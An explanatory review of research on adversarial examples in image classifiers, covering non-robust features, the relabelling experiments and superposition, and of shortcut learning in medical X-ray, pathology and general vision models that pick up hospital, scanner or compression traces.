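People can see texture and small patches, even if they rarely rely on them, but image networks also respond to patterns too faint for people to notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. For example, a network may classify a photograph of a dog correctly, then label it a cat after changes to the pixels that no person can see.

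The usual way to make an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal values would affect the error, then adjusts the values to reduce it. An attacker keeps those values fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels. The attacker chooses a wrong category as the target, then repeatedly changes the pixels slightly to make that category more probable. Whenever the total change exceeds a chosen limit, ε, the attacker scales it back.

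Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to predict the category of new pictures. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as flaws in the network, caused for instance by overfitting to the training pictures. If that were the whole explanation, better training might remove them.

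### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all pictures. Their definitions use two categories, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. Below, E stands for the average over all pictures, and δ for any change the attacker may make to the picture.

- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ is greater than 0. In other words, it correlates with the label.
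- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ is greater than 0. It still correlates with the label when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture.
- A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above 0, but does not meet the second even for γ = 0. The attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

An artificial example shows how a feature can be both very useful and easy to reverse. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's value is 0.02 · y, where the label y is +1 or −1, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all the pixels keeps the signal at 0.02 but divides the standard deviation of the noise by √10,000 = 100, to 0.01. The average is typically two standard deviations from zero on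 the correct side, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

An attacker then shifts every pixel by 0.04 against the label. The shift is tiny compared with the noise, so the picture looks the same, but the expected average moves from 0.02 · y to −0.02 · y and accuracy falls to 2.3%. With the feature scaled to a variance of 1, its usefulness falls from 0.89 to −0.89 under the attack.

The pictures could also contain one large, clearly visible spot with a value of +1 or −1 that matches the label in 95% of them. The spot's usefulness is 0.90, and a shift of 0.04 lowers this only to 0.86. Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting the label, whether or not an attacker could reverse the feature it uses. It therefore doesn't favor the spot over the average, and a network that combines the two will be more accurate than one that uses the spot alone. Adversarial training alters the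 training pictures to fool the network as it learns, so relying on easily reversed features makes its predictions worse during training.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to train a network on such features alone. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories, such as cats, frogs and trucks. It had six steps:

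1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Choose a target category for every training picture. One version of the experiment chose targets at random. The other used a fixed rule that moved each category to the next one on the list, so that all pictures of one category had the same wrong target.
3. Use PGD to alter each picture slightly until the network assigns it to the target category.
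4. Replace the picture's correct label with the target.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers limited how much each picture could change, measuring the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. For CIFAR-10, with colour values running from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

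They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine groups of animals. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would get 10% right. The baseline for restricted ImageNet is less clear because its groups differ greatly in size. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 original categories, and frogs only three. If the test set has the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would get about 58% right. But the new labels would not teach a network to do this, since random targets make all nine groups equally common and the fixed rule gives the dog pictures another group's label.

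Accuracy is lower with fixed targets, but the results are more informative. Suppose that the fixed rule gives every cat the label "dog". A network that learns to recognise cats by their ears and whiskers will then call an unaltered cat a dog. Visible features are paired with the wrong label throughout this training set, so learning them should reduce accuracy on the test pictures. The new network still labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and it gave only 16.2% the wrong label that the rule had paired with their visible features.

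In a control experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the pictures using an adversarially trained network, which therefore relied less on non-robust features. The new network then learned mostly from what people can see. With fixed targets, it gave the shifted answer for 65.5% of the test pictures and the correct answer for only 5.8%. The main experiment's success therefore depends on what the first network had learned, and small changes to a picture don't always carry a useful signal.

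Non-robust features may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. If such a feature is in the photographs, separately trained networks can all learn it. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

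### Rebuilding pictures to remove non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to use an adversarially trained network to build a "robustified" training set that contained only robust features. For each training picture x, they took a different picture at random and gradually altered it to bring its values in the network's second-to-last layer as close as possible to those for x. They then gave the altered picture the label of x.

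The new picture should reproduce the features of x that the robust network uses. Its other features come from the random starting picture, so they should be useless for predicting the label. For comparison, the researchers repeated this with an ordinary network, which produced pictures that still looked much like their starting points. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set of pictures. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures and on test pictures altered by an attack.

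| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made a network considerably harder to fool, so adversarial examples arise partly from the data. But the network was still much easier to fool than an adversarially trained one.

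Later studies found an even larger gap under other attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, limited the change to each colour value instead of the total change. At a limit of 8/255, their adversarially trained network was still 61.6% accurate, while the one trained on robustified pictures was only 2.0% accurate. When they used the second network to rebuild the pictures again, the results resembled those from an ordinary network, so it had evidently learned non-robust features from pictures that were supposed to have none. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features partly consist of non-robust ones, so a network can learn the non-robust parts even from pictures that show the whole feature. The robustified set is therefore weaker evidence that robust and non-robust features are cleanly divided than the relabelling experiment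 is that useful non-robust features exist.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), which contains several comments by other researchers on the work and its authors' replies.

Gabriel Goh objected that visible features might have leaked into the small changes. The replies illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust, because an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, which isn't enough to change its sign. With random targets, cats and dogs are equally common under each new label, so the feature is at first uncorrelated with the label. After the attack, it averages +0.1 in the pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 in those labelled "dog". A new network can learn from this small difference that positive values mean "cat",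 and it will then classify unaltered cats and dogs perfectly.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leakage by training a classifier on only ten simple, provably robust features. Trained on the random-target pictures, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure appears to be for restricted ImageNet, and the total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so leakage explains at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. More complex robust features might explain more.

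Leakage cannot explain the result with fixed targets. In that version, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of about 0.9 after the attack, and a dog labelled "cat" has about −0.9, so a classifier that relies on the robust feature learns the wrong answer. Goh's classifier scored 6.8% after training on those pictures, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version partly to rule out leakage, and Goh agreed that it was stronger evidence. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% result.

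*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also found a problem with the definition. It showed that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its robust usefulness is its ordinary correlation with the label minus a penalty that grows with ε. A useful feature can have a large penalty because it adds up many weak signals, as in the 10,000-pixel example, or because it mixes a robust, useful feature, such as the colour of the sky, with something useless that a tiny change can alter greatly. The mixture meets the definition of useful and non-robust, even though it predicts the label only because of the sky. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that such mixtures could not have produced the fixed-target result, because the attack would have altered only the useless part and the new network would have learned to associate the sky with the wrong label.

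Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might just be copying what the first one had learned, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description but did not consider it an objection. The experiment also worked when the two networks had different designs, so the new network could not be copying the first one's internal values. And copying the first network's features would help on unaltered test pictures only if those features predicted the correct labels.

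### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature that another network can learn. In Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, the attack has two goals: to make one network give the target answer and to keep ten similar networks giving the correct answer. If L is the error of a network, f the network under attack and f₁ to f₁₀ the others, the attack looks for a small change that minimises

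L(f, target) + average of L(f₁, correct) to L(f₁₀, correct).

This should exclude any pattern that all the networks learned from the data. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the resulting pictures. The table compares these pictures with ordinary PGD examples. "Shifted answers" are the answers the fixed rule assigned to each category.

| Attack and type of limit | Fools a newly trained network | Correct answers after relabelled training | Shifted answers after relabelled training |
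|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, total change | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, total change | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, change per colour value | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, change per colour value | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the original network about 99% of the time but almost never fooled a new one. A network trained on these examples learned only to associate their visible features with the wrong labels.

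Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples using data that should contain no non-robust features. Each picture was entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the pictures had the wrong label. A simple classifier can tell the black pictures from the white ones even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But once a network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 reversed almost all of its answers. The same network was robust early in training, before it had memorised the labels.

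Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing flaws such as overfitting would therefore not be enough to get rid of adversarial examples. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this claim.

The replies also stressed that networks can prefer non-robust features to visible ones, citing the 43.7% of answers that were correct against the 16.2% that were shifted. Nakkiran's PGD results show that this preference depends on the attack. When the attack limited the change to each colour value, the new network gave more shifted answers than correct ones. It was still right more than twice as often as chance, so it had learned something from the changes.

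To separate the two types in ordinary attacks, Crawford and colleagues compared the network under attack with four others of the same design that had different random starting values. Their score is

distance between the four networks' average answers to the original and the altered picture / usual distance for two ordinary pictures from those two categories.

A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as they would to a real change of category, which suggests that the change uses a feature of the data. A score near 0 means that the other networks' outputs barely change, and Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs. The table shows how often successful attacks on CIFAR-10 scored below 0.1.

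| Largest change to a colour value | Score below 0.1, ordinary training | Score below 0.1, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploited quirks of a single network, while stronger attacks almost always used features that the networks shared. Sharpness-aware training, which favors weights that still work well after small changes, made the quirks rarer but did not increase the average change needed to alter the shared features. Adversarial training made that change about four times as large. This supports the view that the quirks and the shared features are separate weaknesses.

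The score is limited because networks of the same design could share a weakness for reasons other than a useful pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues therefore repeated the relabelling experiment, which is a more direct test. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets, compared with 11.3% and 7.8% for examples made by Nakkiran's method. The changes that fooled other networks were thus also the ones from which a new network learned something about real pictures.

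### Usefulness beyond naming the category

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features help a network trained with labels, but argue that a real feature should be useful for other kinds of learning too. They trained networks on rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures using three methods that need no labels: matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original pictures.

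Across the four training methods, including ordinary training with labels, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for pictures with robust features and 0.307 for those with non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that adversarial examples usually transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

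The result is less surprising given how the pictures were made. A picture with non-robust features looks like its random starting point, and only a faint pattern in it matches the label. A network that has to fill in hidden patches gains little from that pattern compared with the content that people can see. The experiment therefore shows that non-robust features are of little use for learning about pictures in general. This is consistent with the finding that they predict the label, which is all that end-to-end training on labelled pictures rewards.

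### Storing more features than there are neurons

None of this explains how a network stores non-robust features. Several recent papers link adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A layer with 20 neurons, each holding one number, can represent 100 features if each feature has its own direction, meaning its own pattern of values across the neurons. At most 20 directions can all be at right angles to each other, so some of the 100 overlap. The overlap causes few problems when only a few features are present at a time.

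Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i, and let vᵢ · vⱼ be the overlap between the directions of features i and j. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

The sum is called interference. Suppose 200 other features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Each adds only 0.005 to the reading for "dog", but together they add 1, just as many harmless changes add up to a large one in the pixel example.

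Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in very small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When each feature was present less often, the networks stored more features, and attacks generally did more damage. However, networks became less vulnerable when they stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the amount of superposition.

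Gorton and Lewis had only indirect measures of superposition in a real image network, ResNet-18. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of features. It made smaller errors on networks that were harder to fool, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, which is expected if attacks work through many small overlaps. But they could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not show that it makes such a network easier to fool. They consider superposition a major cause of this vulnerability, and possibly the main one.

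Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more limited claim. They studied the last layer of a classifier, where each category has a known direction and they could measure the overlaps between directions exactly. In a small artificial task, they calculated the most effective attack from these overlaps, and PGD found nearly the same one. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were categories, the directions no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Networks with similar overlaps could also be fooled by the same examples. The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the training data forced separate networks into the same arrangement.

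They then trained vision transformers on photographs and varied the width of the layer just before the answer. An attack that turns a truck into a car also changes the scores of unrelated categories, for example by lowering "horse" and raising "ship". The researchers used the overlaps to predict these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten categories, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The narrower network was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%.

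In a network without a narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues increased a common training penalty on large internal values, which led the network to use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference in the last layer can therefore matter in a network of normal width, but how much depends on the training. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary. The 10,000-pixel example also shows that it isn't necessary, because a single neuron can hold the average and represent nothing else, yet an attacker can easily reverse it.

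Superposition is about how a network stores information, while non-robust features are part of the pictures themselves, so the two explanations are compatible. Elimadi (2026) combines them in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposing that adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, leaving fewer to store and so less overlap. To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 at two of the settings.

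The setup made this result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so an attack could easily swamp the weak ones. The network also had to reconstruct its input instead of predicting a label, so the weak features were not "useful" in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. And Elimadi chose the four settings from a range in which adversarial training was already known to make the network drop more features. The explanation is plausible, but it still needs to be tested on real images.

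### Neurons with one main job

Recent findings about single neurons make it less likely that superposition is the main cause. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued against the standard view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job if positive and negative values are counted separately. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If networks share neurons among features less than researchers had assumed, attackers may have less interference to exploit.

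However, these findings do not rule out interference, for three reasons. A neuron that responds mainly to one feature may also respond weakly to others, and weak overlaps are sufficient for an attack if there are enough of them. A neuron that rarely combines unrelated concepts on ordinary inputs may do so on an adversarial one, which activates features in unusual combinations. And a neuron that represents one feature with positive values and another with negative values still stores two features in one dimension. This mild form of superposition resembles the opposite pairs that made Gorton and Lewis's small networks less vulnerable.

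Cammarata's estimate also comes from a language model, while the experiments on adversarial examples used image classifiers. The position of Stevinson and colleagues is still the best supported. They hold that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but that nobody has shown how much it contributes in ordinary image networks. The evidence for non-robust features does not depend on how much superposition contributes, because the relabelling experiment tests what a network can learn from the images, regardless of how the network stores what it learns.

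### Faint signals and engineered stages

A designer's edges-to-outline program would have no stage that adds up thousands of changes too small to see. Yet in the fixed-target experiment, such signals were enough to classify 43.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, even though everything visible in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has rediscovered the designer's stages. Ilyas and colleagues add that, as long as a network relies on these features, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

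Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained a network on fixed-target pictures, then tested it on robustified ones, which should contain only robust features. If the non-robust features were unrelated to the visible patterns, the network should have scored below the 10% expected from guessing. It scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. The effect is small and could also have another explanation, because Crawford and colleagues found that robustified pictures still contain non-robust features. But if Springer and colleagues are right, some non-robust features may be fragments of what an engineered stage would detect.

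The relabelling experiment also doesn't show that ordinary networks lack the engineered stages. The researchers designed the training set so that visible features would be useless or misleading, whereas a network trained on ordinary pictures can learn from both visible features and faint signals. Adversarial examples show that the faint signals can outweigh the visible features in its answer, as location outweighed shape in the stars and moons example.

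Other results suggest that ordinary networks do learn visible features. In the study by Springer and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified up to 79.9% of robustified CIFAR-10 pictures, although leftover non-robust features may have helped. Adversarially trained networks reach 90.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures while relying much less on signals that a small change can reverse, so robust features are enough for most of that accuracy.

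Even a robust feature need not come from an engineered stage, because texture or a patch of colour can survive small pixel changes as well as an outline can. The experiments on adversarial examples did not test for a stage that assembles parts into an object, so they do not show whether ordinary networks have one.

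## Classifying images by how and where they were taken

Every picture carries traces of the equipment that produced it. X-ray machines differ in contrast, cameras differ in noise, and websites compress uploaded photographs. These traces can predict the label even though they show nothing about the patient or the object, for example if one hospital treats sicker patients than another.

An engineer's program for reading chest X-rays would find the lungs, look for an abnormality in them and then name it. None of these stages requires information about which hospital took the picture.

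### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained CNNs on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a CNN gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect CNN would have an AUC of 1.

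A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The first figure is misleadingly high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, would therefore reach 0.861. That ranking can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital, and when tested on each hospital separately, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

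Another CNN, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have removed the cue. A CNN also distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia.

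To test whether networks use the hospital where an image was taken to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
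| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on X-rays from Indiana. When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did about equally well on both sets. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the experiment is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia when it was informative.

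### COVID-19 and the position of the shoulders

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The groups had often taken all their positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) trained networks the same way. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their second came from a single region of Spain, again with positive and negative images in separate collections.

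The networks did well on new images from their own dataset, but those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset. Simpler networks did no better.

DeGrave and colleagues then trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks altered the text markers and the edges of the picture, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19. The altered pictures reliably changed the diagnosis, but too many features had changed at once to show which ones mattered.

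Editing X-rays by hand tested individual cues more specifically. Replacing the marker in one negative X-ray with one typical of positive images raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The reverse swap in a positive X-ray lowered the log-odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely or never had as large an effect. Each edit was tried on only one or two images, so the experiment shows how strong these cues can be but not how often they determine the diagnosis.

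Testing at a new hospital doesn't catch every such cue. The difference in patient position, for instance, was similar in both datasets, so a network that relied on it in one could still do well on the other. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. These networks probably did little direct harm, since DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

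### Current medical models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a big collection of images and then reused by other developers, often without changes. The network turns each image into a vector, and a small classifier predicts the diagnosis from that vector.

In pathology, where the images show stained slices of tissue, these vectors depend heavily on the laboratory. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared which images had the most similar vectors in ten models. In nine of them, similarity depended more on the medical centre than on the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reviews this work, adds that classifiers could identify the centre with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model, and that diagnostic errors often traced to similar-looking images from the same centre. It also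 cites a later comparison of 20 models, none of which was fully robust.

Developers can reduce the problem with further training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that such training raised a robustness score for every model tested, in many cases to around 0.9, and only slightly changed how well the vectors separated types of tissue. The models could evidently distinguish the tissues without most of the information about the laboratory.

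Chest X-ray models show a similar pattern. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models. Agreement between the models about which X-rays are similar depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings. When two radiologists judged which of two X-rays was clinically closer to a third, no model matched their choices significantly more often than chance.

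As *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, such results do not show that a diagnosis relies on the scanner or hospital. Evidence of reliance is weaker. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube visible on X-rays. An older CNN detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when there was a drain and 0.770 when there was none. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, in a model trained on X-rays and medical reports.

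The smaller gap doesn't prove that the newer model makes no use of drains. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have compared sick and healthy patients with the same drain status, in which case drains couldn't help the model tell them apart. Their drain labels were also unreliable, since three of the five "no drain" X-rays they inspected contained a drain. Current medical models still encode where an image came from, but how much this affects their diagnoses is much less certain than it was for the networks of 2018 and 2020.

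### Camera traces in general-purpose models

Models trained on everyday photographs also encode how a picture was made. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 vision encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a vector for other programs to use. Some were trained with category labels, some with captions, and some on pictures alone.

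The researchers saved ImageNet pictures with one of six JPEG compression settings. The differences were often too small to see, yet simple classifiers could identify the setting from the vectors of some caption-trained encoders with over 80% accuracy. To test for traces of the camera itself, the researchers used photographs from Flickr and covered the central 95% of each one, so that the classifiers could not infer the camera from the subject. The classifiers identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing. They also identified exposure and other camera settings at rates above chance.

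Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues followed this up in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), which investigates where the sensitivity comes from using two measures. Metadata prediction is how accurately a simple classifier predicts a setting from the frozen vectors, as in the experiments above. Semantic prediction distraction is how much the setting disrupts recognition of the object.

To measure distraction by compression, they label a test picture according to the training pictures with the most similar vectors. Suppose that the test picture shows a dog. In the helpful condition, the other dogs have the same compression setting as the test picture and everything else has a different one. In the unhelpful condition, this is reversed. The score is

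distraction = |accuracy in the helpful condition − accuracy in the unhelpful condition|.

An encoder that ignored compression would score 0. For cameras, the researchers use 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same thing photographed with a smartphone and with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder has to find its partner among distractors. The score is the difference between the encoder's success rate when the distractors come from the same type of camera as the given photograph and its success rate when they come from the other type. In the earlier study, an encoder with nearly perfect success could fall below 85% when the distractors came from the same type of camera.

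Both conditions for compression are deliberately extreme, since the images in one category rarely all share a compression setting that no other category has. The measure is also based on similarity between vectors, so a classifier trained on top of the encoder might be less affected by these settings.

### Tying each category to a compression setting

Stojnić and colleagues suspected that networks learn these traces because they correlate with what the pictures show. In ImageNet, the correlation between category and compression is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 categories, and networks trained on that version were more sensitive. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers also created the correlation themselves:

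1. Define 22 compression settings, using 11 levels of quality and two ways of storing colour.
2. Assign one setting at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.
3. Save each training picture with its category's setting with probability p, and otherwise with a setting chosen at random.
4. Train a new ResNet-50 for each of several values of p from 0 to 100%, and apply both measures.

At p = 0, compression was unrelated to category, and a classifier could barely identify the compression settings from the network's vectors. As p rose, the settings became easier to identify and caused more distraction. Strong correlations also made the network worse at recognising objects in the original test pictures. But its accuracy rose on test pictures saved with the same category-specific settings as the training pictures, so the network was using compression to identify the category.

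Resizing, the camera's manufacturer and its aperture (the size of the lens opening) also became easier to read from the vectors, even though the researchers had not manipulated these traces. A network that learns to use one kind of faint trace apparently becomes better at detecting such traces in general. The results were similar for two vision transformers and when the researchers tied categories to resizing instead of compression.

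In an ordinary ResNet-50, traces of compression became easier to read over the first three of five blocks of layers, then harder as later layers discarded some of them. In a network trained with a strong correlation, the traces kept getting easier to read.

Even at p = 100%, compression could not replace object recognition. With 22 compression settings for 1,000 categories, about 45 categories share each setting, so a network using only the setting could classify about 2% of pictures correctly. To do better, it had to use the picture's content to choose among the 45.

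### Photographs with captions

Caption-trained encoders have no fixed categories, so Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of web pictures into 6,238 topics. They used Re-LAION-2B, a collection in which about 40 million pictures still include the camera's settings. These settings correlate with topics. For example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players.

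They drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures, with weaker, natural and stronger correlations (0.166, 0.255 and 0.396), and trained networks on each using CLIP's training method. The stronger correlation consistently increased distraction by the camera and reduced recognition accuracy, while the weaker one tended to do the opposite. The results for readability were less clear. This supports the same explanation for captioned pictures, but less conclusively than the compression experiment, because strengthening the correlation meant choosing different photographs instead of saving the same ones differently.

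### Reducing the sensitivity

Randomly altering the training images makes traces less reliable. Blurring greatly reduced sensitivity to compression and resizing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced both. DINOv2, one of the least sensitive encoders, was trained with the same combination.

The researchers also corrected trained networks by adding one linear layer, which computes each new value as a weighted sum of the old ones. They trained this layer to prevent a classifier from identifying the compression setting from its output, while keeping the vectors close to the originals. The table shows the effect of both methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

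| | Guessing | Default training | Extra random changes | Extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression read correctly | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% |
| Resizing read correctly | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% |
| Manufacturer read correctly | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Distraction by compression (points) | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Distraction by resizing (points) | – | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
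| Distraction by camera type (points) | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Objects recognised correctly | – | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% |

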